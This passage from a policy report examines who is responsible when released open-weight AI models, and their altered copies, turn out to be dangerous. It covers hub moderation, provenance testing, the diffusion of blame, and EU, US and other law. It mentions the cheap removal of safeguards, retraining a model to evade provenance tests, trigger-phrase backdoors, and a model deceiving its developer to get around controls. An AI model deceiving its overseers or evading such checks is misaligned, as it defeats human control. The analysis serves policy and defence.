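Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, announced on 3 September 2026, would put these decisions under a much larger company. Huang promised that the hub would remain open to models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. He also wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he did not mention the content policy or the staff who enforce it.

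Money could solve some of the problems described above. Nvidia could easily afford more moderators, and it has the chips to test popular models for dangerous abilities on a scale Hugging Face would struggle to match. With its own test results, the hub would no longer have to wait for a journalist or a public evaluator before looking into a model.

But Nvidia also has more at stake in each decision. It is the largest contributor of open models to the hub, and it would have to rule on complaints about both its own models and competing ones. It also sells the chips most people use to run models, and a popular model helps sell chips whether or not it is safe. If the rule had no stated criteria, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether these interests had led to bad decisions.

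In late October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). Reuters relied on two people familiar with the matter, and CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*, 2026). The department's reported concern is competition, so the inquiry may end without any conditions on how Hugging Face handles dangerous models.

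The deal has not closed, and Hugging Face's existing policy still applies. If the deal closes, the first sign of a change might be a revised policy or a dispute over one of Nvidia's models. Under the current terms, a policy revision takes effect ten days after Hugging Face posts it.

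## How responsibility divides among altered copies

A complaint to a hub usually concerns one page, but a popular model can have hundreds of derivatives, each with its own page and often its own uploader. If an evaluator finds a danger in the base model, someone has to find the derivatives that share it and persuade the people who control them to act, though each of those people can usually name someone else who should act first.

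### Kinds of derivative

There are four main kinds, and people often combine them.

| Kind | What it changes | Who typically makes and uploads it | How people run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Some or all of the base model's weights | Companies, researchers and hobbyists | On their own machines or through an inference host |
| Adapter | Nothing in the base model; a small extra file adjusts its behaviour | Often hobbyists, especially for images | Together with a copy of the base model |
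| Merge | It combines the weights of two or more models | Often hobbyists | Like any full model |
| Compressed version | The precision of each stored weight | Often groups that specialise in repackaging | On personal computers and cheaper servers |

Unlike most altered copies, an adapter contains none of the developer's weights. The celebrity LoRAs that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face were adapters, and they do nothing until a user loads them with an image or video model.

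*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives. Only 18 were made directly from IBM's model, 13 by compressing it and five by training it further. The other 128 descended from two of those five. If IBM had discovered a problem and written to everyone who worked directly from its model, it would have covered about one derivative in eight. Some lines of descent on Hugging Face run to nearly 40 generations.

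Derivatives also get a large share of downloads. In their study of Hugging Face's download history, Longpre and colleagues found that 21% of downloads went to models fine-tuned on examples, 16% to models trained further on large amounts of raw data, and 4% to compressed versions. About 7% went to models that had been changed two or more times. Compressed versions grew from almost nothing in 2022 to about 12% of downloads in 2025.

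Much of this repackaging comes from a few groups. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. They mostly convert other organisations' models into formats that run more efficiently. Three messages could therefore get a warning to the people behind those downloads. Individuals are harder to reach, and by 2025 models from unaffiliated users accounted for 39% of downloads, slightly more than models from companies.

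Some uploaders make derivatives specifically to remove safeguards. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number of such models on Hugging Face at about 7,000.

### Licences and warnings get lost

Altered copies of a model often don't keep the developer's licence and model card. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between a model and its direct derivative and found that they differed in 15% of cases. Most changes were from restrictive licences to looser ones. Google's Gemma terms, for example, prohibit certain uses and require anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the terms. When a derivative of Gemma has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such conditions.

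A new licence label doesn't necessarily free anyone from the original terms, but a user who sees "MIT" on the page has little reason to look for them. In 2025, 31% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined were of models with no documented licence.

A derivative's model card is on average about half as long as the original model's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording indicates they were generated automatically. If the developer later adds a warning, each uploader has to copy it by hand.

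Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that uploaders had declared. Uploaders who don't name the base model may be even less careful about its licence, so the true losses could be larger.

### When a finding carries over

Suppose an evaluator shows that a base model can write working exploits. Repeating the test on every derivative would be expensive, so people need some idea of what to expect from the untested ones.

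| Finding | If the base model has it, do derivatives? | If a derivative has it, does the base model? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful ability | Usually, and further training can increase it | Perhaps, especially if the modifier did little training |
| Weak safeguards | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| Hidden malicious behaviour | Often, though further training may weaken it | Only if it was there before the modification |
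| Unlawful training data | Yes, through the weights they inherit | Not if the modifier added the data |

Derivatives resemble their base models even in small ways. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with its chat version on 40 random multiple-choice questions, and the two chose the same answer on 32. An unrelated model, Qwen3-1.7B, matched the base model on 21. This comparison is a little unfair because the unrelated model is much smaller and probably knows fewer of the right answers. But the paper also tested 40 questions that the base model consistently got wrong in an unusual way. The chat version repeated 39 of those mistakes, and the unrelated model repeated 10.

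If such odd mistakes survive further training, an ability that took months to train probably does too. This evidence is indirect, since answering a quiz is very different from writing an exploit. Direct tests of whether derivatives keep dangerous abilities seem to be rare, and heavy compression or training on a narrow task could damage an ability. A hub that has to act quickly should probably treat a dangerous model's derivatives as dangerous until someone tests them.

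Derivatives of a safe model may not be safe. Nvidia's version of Llama 3.1 405B solved most of a mathematics competition on which the original scored zero, and a harmful ability could grow in the same way.

Safeguards are much less predictable. In OctoAI's test, WizardLM-2 did better than its base model on ordinary prompts but slightly worse on prompts designed as attacks. An evaluator who had tested only the base model would have misjudged the derivative on both kinds of prompts. A safeguard result therefore applies to the copy tested and perhaps to lightly compressed versions of it.

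Hidden malicious behaviour is easier to check for once someone has found it. If a certain phrase makes the base model insert a security hole, anyone can type that phrase into a derivative and see whether it does the same. If it does, the derivative has the behaviour too. A clean result doesn't prove the derivative is safe, because further training might have changed the phrase that triggers the behaviour.

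A danger that a modifier added is weak evidence about the base model. The trojans that Düzgün found, for example, were no reason to suspect the original models. Blame is harder to assign when a little further training turns a harmless-looking model into a dangerous one. One test would be to give an unrelated model of similar size the same training. If only the first becomes dangerous, its base model probably had much of the ability already.

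### How to find the derivatives

The easiest way to find derivatives is to search the hub for every model whose page lists the base model, but this misses models whose uploaders left that field empty or filled it in wrongly. Another way is to search by file hash, which finds only exact copies.

A developer can also plant a watermark, a hidden signal in the weights or the answers, but only before release. For models that are already out, someone has to compare the models. A hub has the files and could compare the weights directly. An outsider who suspects that a company's chatbot runs on a dangerous model can only send the chatbot questions.

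Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. The tester sends the same short prompts to the suspect model and the base model and records only the next token that each produces. The prompts are ones with no obvious continuation, since almost every model completes "To be or not to" in the same way. The similarity of the two models is

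μ = (prompts on which both give the same token) / (all prompts).

This number means little alone because unrelated models also agree some of the time. So the tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with each of a set of control models, which are unrelated to the base model but have similar abilities. If the suspect agrees with the base model significantly more often than with every control, the tester concludes that the suspect is a derivative. With 3,000 prompts, the gap between 45% agreement with the base model and 40% with the closest control would be far too large to attribute to chance. The test also corrects for the number of comparisons, since with enough controls some gaps would look significant by chance.

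On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the test found 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it identified as derivatives were derivatives. These figures assume the tester doesn't know which base model to suspect. After a dangerous finding the tester does know, and in that easier version nearly all identifications were correct.

The experiment only covered models of up to 4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GLM-5.3's size. Badly chosen controls can ruin the test. With only four controls, picked at random, more than 90% of the identifications in the more varied of the two collections were wrong. Using more prompts finds more derivatives but also produces more false matches, because the test becomes sensitive to slight similarities between unrelated models. Heavy further training can hide a real relationship.

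The format of the questions also matters. Zhang and colleagues tried the same test on 770 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters. At a threshold that would wrongly flag only 1% of unrelated models as related, the test identified 19.4% of the related pairs. Many of the base models had received plain text, while their derivatives received the same text in a chat format. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods identified 81.6%.

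Their own method, Stemma, is less sensitive to this. It uses the kind of unusual mistakes described above, as a teacher might detect copying when two students give the same strange wrong answers. It found 87.8% of the related pairs at the same 1% rate of false accusations, and checking a suspect model took 38 seconds.

That 1% becomes a problem when someone searches a whole hub. Suppose 300 undeclared derivatives are hidden among 100,000 models. Stemma would find about 263 of them and wrongly flag about 997 other models, so only about one flag in five would be correct. A hub would need a second check, such as comparing the weights, before it removed anything. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a Stemma score as the sole basis for enforcement.

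Neither research team tested its method against someone trying to hide a model's origin. Stemma's questions come mainly from one public collection, so someone modifying a model could train it to answer those questions differently. People who know their derivative is dangerous have the most reason to do this.

### What remains after a search

In a hypothetical case with fairly optimistic numbers, a base model turns out to be dangerous and has 1,000 public derivatives, of which 700 name the base model and 300 don't. Tests identify 80% of the 300, and hubs and inference hosts remove 90% of all identified derivatives.

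| | Derivatives | Found | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the base model | 700 | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| Don't name it | 300 | 240 | 216 | 84 |
| Total | 1,000 | 940 | 846 | 154 |

Most of the 154 that remain come from the uploaders who didn't name the base model, although those uploaders made fewer than a third of the derivatives. The 154 don't include private copies, which nobody can count.

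In this example, getting hubs and hosts to remove the copies already found would help more than improving the tests. With perfect tests and the same rate of removal, 100 derivatives would remain. If hubs and hosts instead removed everything that the imperfect tests found, only 60 would remain.

Far more derivatives would remain if uploaders started hiding which base model they used. If only 400 of the 1,000 derivatives named it and tests found half of the rest, searchers would find 700, hubs and hosts would remove 630, and 370 would remain. A strict removal policy could cause uploaders to hide the base model, since naming it would make a derivative easier to remove. But uploaders who don't name it lose the visitors who come from the base model's page, so many would probably still do so.

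### How each party can blame another

Suppose a criminal uses an altered copy of a model to break into a hospital's network. The developer can point to the modifier, who removed the safeguards, and the modifier can point to the user, who chose the target. The hub can point to the uploader, who accepted its rules. If the criminal reached the model through an inference host, the host can point to the licence, which allows anyone to offer the model commercially. All of these claims may be true, but the hospital still doesn't know whom to ask for help.

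*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which it is hard even to find the party that could fix a problem. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists conditions that make accountability fail, including supply chains that cross several organisations and harms that nobody can trace to a cause.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm but almost always thought that preventing it was someone else's job. One who worked on general tools compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demos from existing components thought the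 final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence companies was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users.

Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the sensible practice of dividing software into parts so that an engineer can work on one without understanding the others. The translation engineer seemed to think he was stating a fact, not making an excuse. If that attitude is common, a warning could reach decent, well-informed people all along the chain without any of them acting on it. The sample is small, though, and the interviews took place before most of today's open-weight language models existed.

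An open-source deepfake project is a closer comparison, because its developers had also given away something they couldn't take back. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people involved in the project, which made face-swapping software. The project publicly opposed using the software to make pornography of people without their consent, but its members gave several reasons why they couldn't do much more to prevent it.

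The licence lets anyone use the software for any purpose. But the project's leaders had applied that licence themselves, and it didn't oblige them to help everybody. They refused technical support to people who wanted to make pornography and banned some who asked for such help.

Another reason was that anyone could remove a built-in filter and publish a version without it. Skilled users could, but one participant thought that technical restrictions would stop many others, because people who want this kind of pornography mostly care about the end result and not how the software works. Skilled users can also remove the safeguards on open-weight models, and once one of them has uploaded a version without safeguards, everyone else can download it. A filter therefore achieves much less if hubs leave such versions up.

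Participants also argued that deepfakes were inevitable, since other programs could do the same thing. This argument is a problem because every project can truthfully make it. In the example above, any uploader can point out that deleting one derivative leaves 999 others. The number falls to 154 only if hundreds of people and companies act anyway.

Finally, some compared the software to paint or Photoshop and left the ethics to the user. That position is reasonable for someone who doesn't know what a particular user is doing. It is weaker for the project leader who sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports and chose to overlook them because the reports helped him improve the software.

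Outside pressure changed the project's behaviour. After Google removed it from search results and GitHub put it behind a login page, its leaders published their position on misuse, cleared pornographic images out of old discussions and adopted a code of conduct. One of them complained that a rival project had faced no such restrictions, even though it linked to a pornographic website. Widder and colleagues chose this project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, so other projects may do less.

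### When the excuses hold

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The proposal concerns businesses that use AI and would leave them with the main responsibility. That wouldn't work when the user is a criminal, but the four criteria are still useful for testing each party's excuses.

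A developer can fairly blame a modifier who added the dangerous ability. The developer of Evo, for example, left out data on human viruses, and someone else later added it. Z.ai could not make the same argument about a derivative of GLM-5.3 that finds software flaws, because it trained the original to find them. The modifier may have removed the safeguards, but Z.ai knew how capable the model was and could have expected someone to remove them.

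People who modify a model differ in what they change and what they know. Someone who deliberately removes safeguards knows what they have changed and can't put all the blame on users. A group that compresses every popular model adds no new abilities but lets more people run the models, and it may not know about the danger. Whether the law treats either as a developer is a separate question.

A hub can't examine millions of uploads, so it can reasonably rely on uploaders to follow the rules until someone reports a page. After that, the hub knows about the problem and controls the page, so the uploader's promise is no longer much of an excuse.

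The inference host has the weakest excuse because it has more control than any other party over how other people use an open-weight model. A licence may allow a company to run a model, but it doesn't require the company to serve everyone or to run it without filters. The host can put its own filter around a derivative that has lost its safeguards, ban a customer, or stop running the model. One participant in the deepfake study noted that some face-swapping apps that run on a company's server already filter out nude pictures.

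Hosts that let customers upload their own derivatives may not know what they are running. They could use a test like Stemma to check each upload against a short list of dangerous base models. Ten checks at 38 seconds each would add about six minutes per upload, though larger models would take longer. Hosts would also have to investigate the matches, because some would be false.

For groups that compress models, and for hubs and hosts, the best excuse is often that they didn't know about a problem. A warning removes that excuse only if it reaches them and names the models they have. If IBM had posted a warning on its page for Granite 3.1, the people who made the 128 more distant derivatives might never have seen it.

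## What the law requires after release

A company that has received a clear warning can't claim it didn't know about the problem, but the law may still allow it to do nothing. The European Union has the most detailed rules on models that are already public, including a new ban on nudification systems, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a nude one.

| Law | Who must report or act | Who can enforce it | Does it reach copies people already have? |
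|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The developer | The European Commission | Only if the developer can reach them |
| EU AI Act, ban on nudification systems | Anyone who supplies such a system, or uses one professionally to make the images | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office | It limits how people may use them but doesn't remove them |
| EU Digital Services Act | A hub that learns of illegal content | National regulators, and the Commission for the largest platforms | Only copies on the hub |
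| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, who must report some incidents | The state's attorney general | No |

### What "recall" means in the AI Act

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. The weights of GLM-5.3 are a model, while a chatbot or coding tool built around them is a system. The Act's definitions are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

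The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Both definitions still refer only to systems, according to the copy of *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which marks the changes.

The law's recall measures don't fit downloaded weights well. Someone who sends a file back to Z.ai still has a copy, unlike a factory that returns a faulty machine. Z.ai could take its own chatbot out of service and ask European companies to do the same with theirs, but it can't disable their copies. Because of the exception for personal use, someone who runs the model at home as a hobby isn't a deployer, so a recall in the strict sense wouldn't cover their copy.

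The definition includes any measure "aiming to achieve" these results, so a developer might be able to comply without getting any copies back. For GLM-5.3, a recall would probably mean deleting the download page, shutting down the service for European customers, publishing a warning, and writing to the hubs, inference hosts and businesses known to have the model. These steps are worth taking, but they are closer to a withdrawal with a public notice than to a car recall.

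### The Commission's power to ask for a recall

The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out what the Commission can ask of the provider of a general-purpose model, which is roughly what other literature on this subject calls the developer. A provider develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or for free. The Commission can ask the provider to meet its ordinary duties under the Act, or to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

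Although the article uses the word "request", the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, may hold talks with the provider before the Commission makes a request. If the provider of a model with systemic risk (explained below) offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

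The EU AI Office should find it easier to evaluate an open-weight model than a closed one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, and that providers who refuse face fines. With GLM-5.3, the experts could download the weights and start testing.

A withdrawal request under Article 93 is less useful for an open-weight model, because it goes only to the provider. If Article 93 had applied in April 2024 and the Commission had asked Microsoft to withdraw WizardLM-2, Microsoft would have deleted the pages, as it did anyway. But the people who re-uploaded the model were not its providers, and neither were the hubs that accepted their copies. The Commission could have asked Microsoft to contact them, but Microsoft couldn't have forced them to delete anything.

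The Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies established elsewhere, according to the copy of Article 2 in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws. It therefore covers Z.ai if the company supplies GLM-5.3 to Europeans as part of its business, even if the weights are free. But collecting a fine from a company in Beijing could be difficult, and an order might achieve little outside Europe, since the Act's definitions concern the EU market. Z.ai could perhaps satisfy a request to restrict the model by blocking European visitors from its download page, while people elsewhere continued to download it.

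### What developers have to report

The heaviest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models and that has a significant effect on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

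A definition that compares a model with the most advanced ones fits open-weight models poorly, because the best of them are usually some months behind. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but not at exploiting them, so whether it counts as one of the most advanced models depends on the test. A model six months behind might not match the leading models on any test but could still help someone break into a hospital's network. If its training took more than 10^25 operations, the presumption would probably still cover it.

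Open-weight models can be exempt from some of the ordinary duties. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines in July on how it interprets the rules for general-purpose models. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the exemption requires a free and open-source licence, no monetisation, and public information on the model's weights, architecture and use. A licence that forbids certain uses, like the one for Llama, may not qualify. Models with systemic risk never qualify, so a developer can't avoid the heaviest duties by publishing the weights.

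One of those duties is to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
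- serious harm to property or the environment

A test result alone is not a serious incident. When Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 attack scenarios, nobody died and no real network failed. A report that a model gives good instructions for making a nerve agent would not qualify either, at least until someone follows them. Hidden malicious behaviour could lead to an incident once it damages a user's systems. Unlawful training data might involve a breach of fundamental rights, but it is debatable whether bad data counts as an incident or malfunction of a system.

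If a criminal used a private copy of GLM-5.3 to shut down a hospital, that could well count as a serious incident, but Z.ai might never find out. The duty to report is therefore weakest for incidents the developer knows little about.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, partly reflects this. Özcan and colleagues explain that because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages their developers to focus on adding safeguards before release, documenting the model clearly, and telling people who build on it about its risks. This advice is sensible, but most of it applies too early to help with a danger discovered a year after release. Telling people about risks could still help then, if developers kept doing it.

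### When a modifier becomes a provider

If someone changes a model enough, they may become a provider themselves, with the same kinds of duties as the original developer. CADE reports that the Commission's guidelines mainly look at how much computing power the change took. The test is

(operations used for the modification) / (operations used to train the original) > 1/3.

For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A fine-tune that takes 10^21 operations uses 0.01% of the original amount and would have to be more than 3,000 times larger to make the person who did it a provider under this test.

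Removing safeguards is likely to fall far below the line. Removing them from GLM-5.3 cost about $1,200, which would rent one Nvidia H100 chip for 500 hours at an assumed price of $2.40 an hour. At 10^15 operations per second, close to its top speed at a common precision, the chip would perform about 2 × 10^21 operations in that time. Z.ai's training total may differ from the 10^25 in the example, but it would have to be more than a thousand times smaller for the modification to reach the line.

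Nvidia's reworking of Llama 3.1 405B was far better at mathematics than the original, but even it probably stayed below the threshold of one-third of the original's training compute. Meta trained the original with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25. The last stage of Nvidia's training took about 140,000 chip-hours, or roughly 5 × 10^23 operations at the same speed, which is about 4% of the threshold. The earlier stages would have to be more than 20 times as large as the last one for the total to reach it.

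The threshold is useful because, without one, a student who adapts a model to write in Catalan might have to produce the same paperwork as Meta. But it is based on computing power, and dangerous modifications can take very little. Merging two models or adding a small adapter also takes almost none compared with the original training.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, and CADE describes the one-third threshold as a particular case in which a modifier may become a provider. The Commission might therefore be able to treat a very dangerous change that uses less compute the same way. Until it does, someone who removes a model's safeguards can reasonably assume that the rules for general-purpose models don't apply to them.

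### When a hub must respond to a notice

A hub that only stores other people's models isn't their provider. A hub that offers only weights may not be a distributor under the Act either, because that category covers companies that make AI *systems* available. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies more clearly to hubs, since it covers online services that store content for their users.

Under the DSA, a hub generally isn't liable for what its users upload unless it knows the content is illegal and fails to act promptly. Anyone can send the hub a notice, and one that explains the problem precisely enough can give the hub that knowledge. The hub then has to decide what to do and tell the sender what it decided.

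These duties depend on whether the content is illegal. If a researcher finds that a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, but no EU or national law forbids publishing such a model, her notice doesn't identify any illegal content, however good her evidence is. The DSA wouldn't require the hub to remove the model, though the hub could still do so under its own rules. The hub would have a clearer legal duty to act on a photo that infringes someone's copyright.

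Even illegal content can stay up for a while. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, points out that the DSA sets no fixed deadline for removal. New rules in the United States and Britain require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours, but they apply to images and wouldn't make a hub delete the model that produced those images.

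Shultz and colleagues also note that the DSA's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks from some legal content. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably too small, although the law counts visitors as well as account holders. If it did qualify, the Commission could ask how it deals with dangerous models in general, without first showing that a particular model is illegal.

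### The ban on nudification systems

Lawmakers can also give hubs and uploaders a duty by making the tool itself illegal. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers more than apps sold for undressing people. It forbids supplying a system intended to make such material. It also forbids supplying a system if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material without "significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

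A general image generator can therefore break the law if its safeguards are poor, even if its developer never intended this use. The regulation lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to complaints. Developers of open-weight models can use the first two, but the others usually work only on a service that somebody controls.

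Like most of the Act, the ban applies to systems, and a downloaded file of weights with no program to run it may not be one. An online tool that turns uploaded photos into nude pictures is clearly a system. The celebrity adapters on Hugging Face are somewhere in between, since they don't work alone but take only a few clicks to load into an image model.

For a developer, much depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. If an ordinary user can make an open image model produce nude pictures of a neighbour by loading an adapter, a victim could argue that nothing significant was modified. The developer could reply that the adapter came from somebody else and changed what the model does. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for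 the result as a new system. This is much stricter than the one-third rule because it applies however little computing power the change took.

Köver adds that AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, had warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others. It feared that this would hold back research and leave the market to a few large companies.

The duty to correct misuse also depends on how the developer released the system. The regulation requires corrective measures only if they are reasonable for that system, and gives open-source release as an example of something to take into account. This is realistic, because developers can't patch copies that other people hold. But it means that a developer who publishes the weights may have to do less to correct misuse afterwards than one who keeps control of them.

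The ban also limits users, so it has some reach over copies people already have. A business may not use even a lawful, well-protected system to make the forbidden images, but it may keep a model with no safeguards as long as it uses the model for something else. Someone who makes such images at home for personal reasons isn't a deployer under the Act, so prosecuting them would depend on ordinary criminal law.

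Evaluators have some protection. For child sexual abuse material, the ban makes an exception where national law provides a defence, and the regulation cites as an example testing whether a system complies with the ban. An evaluator would still need to check their own country's law before trying to generate such material.

### Whether the ban reaches hubs

Hugging Face has many tools that seem to fall under the ban. In July 2026 the nonprofit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design*, a study of Hugging Face's apps, which are called Spaces. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools undressed a woman in response to a plain six-word request. Only 3% of the tools in the audit had any moderation. Hugging Face users also compared undressing services and scored them on how well they preserved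 a person's face.

Stan cites this as a reason a ban on apps would be misdirected, since the tools are on Hugging Face and don't need to be apps. The final text is broader and covers any AI system, which seems to include a Space that edits photos. It is less clear who is responsible for the Space. Under the Act's definitions, supplying a system means making it available "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free. A hobbyist who puts a Space online for fun might therefore not be supplying it in the legal sense.

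Hugging Face is a business, but it usually didn't make the Space or put its name on it. The ban also refers to placing a system on the market, which the Act defines as making it available for the first time. A hub that hosts a system somebody else has already released may not be placing it on the market.

The ban could still affect the hub indirectly. If a Space is illegal under the AI Act, a notice about it should count as a notice about illegal content under the DSA, and the hub could become liable if it ignored the notice. The nerve agent researcher has no such option, so by banning one kind of tool, the EU has probably given people who report it more power than people who report something that could kill thousands.

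The authorities may not interpret the ban this way. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027. On the ban's first day, the Commission also sent questions under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but it didn't name any model hub. In October, Shultz and colleagues had called for the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests they didn't think it clearly did.

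National authorities will do much of the enforcement. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy. It has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, according to Köver. National authorities can remove unsafe AI products from the EU market, as Euronews (2026) reports, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court.

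The AI Office handles systems made by the same company, or group of companies, as the general-purpose model they run on. It also handles systems that are part of the largest platforms. The office would therefore handle Z.ai's own chatbot, while a national authority would handle a small firm's chatbot built on GLM-5.3. If a national authority thinks a company under the AI Office has broken the rules, it can ask the office to step in, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. By comparison, the four outside evaluations of GLM-5.3 took about two months in total.

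Once the AI Office acts against a company it can reach, it can inspect offices, order access to a system, demand corrective action and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. But inspectors who searched Z.ai's offices would not learn who had downloaded the model anonymously from a hub.

There are also many copies. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 public models made to imitate particular people, mostly on Civitai. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models targeted women. A regulator could work through 35,000 pages, especially with help from the two hubs involved, but it has no comparable list of the people who downloaded the models.

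### The United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B would fall well below that. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law lists involve harm that has already happened. An exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. As in the EU, an evaluator's discovery that a model is good at hacking would not normally have to be reported.

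The law also doesn't require anyone to get copies back. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, but only the copies and derivatives they controlled. Its drafters apparently recognised that a shutdown duty couldn't sensibly cover weights on other people's computers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

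The United States had no enforceable federal rules specifically for open-weight models when Özcan and colleagues reviewed the law in July 2025. President Trump had cancelled an earlier order that set reporting requirements for advanced developers, and the government's guidance on managing AI risks was voluntary.

Two days after the AI Forensics study came out, a US senator wrote to Hugging Face to ask how the company had reviewed image-editing Spaces and other third-party tools before they became public (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). A letter like this can embarrass a company into acting, but it isn't an order to remove anything.

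*Responsibility follows control*, an essay published on dri.es in the summer of 2026, describes reports that American officials were discussing measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights.

A restriction on use, unlike a recall, would apply to the people who have the copies. A bank that had downloaded GLM-5.3 would have to stop using it, even though neither Z.ai nor the government could disable the bank's copy. Such a restriction might work well against hidden malicious behaviour, where the bank is the likely victim and would probably want to stop anyway. It would be much less effective against harmful abilities, since a criminal who uses the model to break into the bank is already committing a more serious offence. A rule based on the developer's nationality would also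 ban safe Chinese models while allowing dangerous American ones.

### China and Britain

China's rules are particularly important because many of the best open-weight models come from there. Its main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the Measures focus more on controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. Such rules could help the government deal with a Chinese chatbot that gives forbidden answers. They are much less suited to cases where an American or Japanese evaluator finds that a Chinese model can write exploits, particularly when the copies are outside China.

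Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the leading public evaluators, but in July 2025 Britain had no law designed specifically for open-weight models. The institute could test Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but its report left the release decision to Moonshot.

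## Proposals for who should own a finding

Existing law rarely gives any one party both the duty and the power to act on a dangerous finding. There are five main proposals for filling this gap, and many people support more than one.

| Proposed owner | When it would act | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before release | Find out what the model can do without its safeguards, and change or withhold it if necessary |
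| Whoever controls the use | Whenever someone runs the model | Limit what the model can do in their product or service |
| Model hub | After a credible report | Assess the finding, label, gate or remove the model, and tell people who downloaded it |
| Public body | After a credible report | Check the finding, record it and make other parties respond |
| Defenders | Before attackers have a similar model | Fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit |

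### The developer, before release

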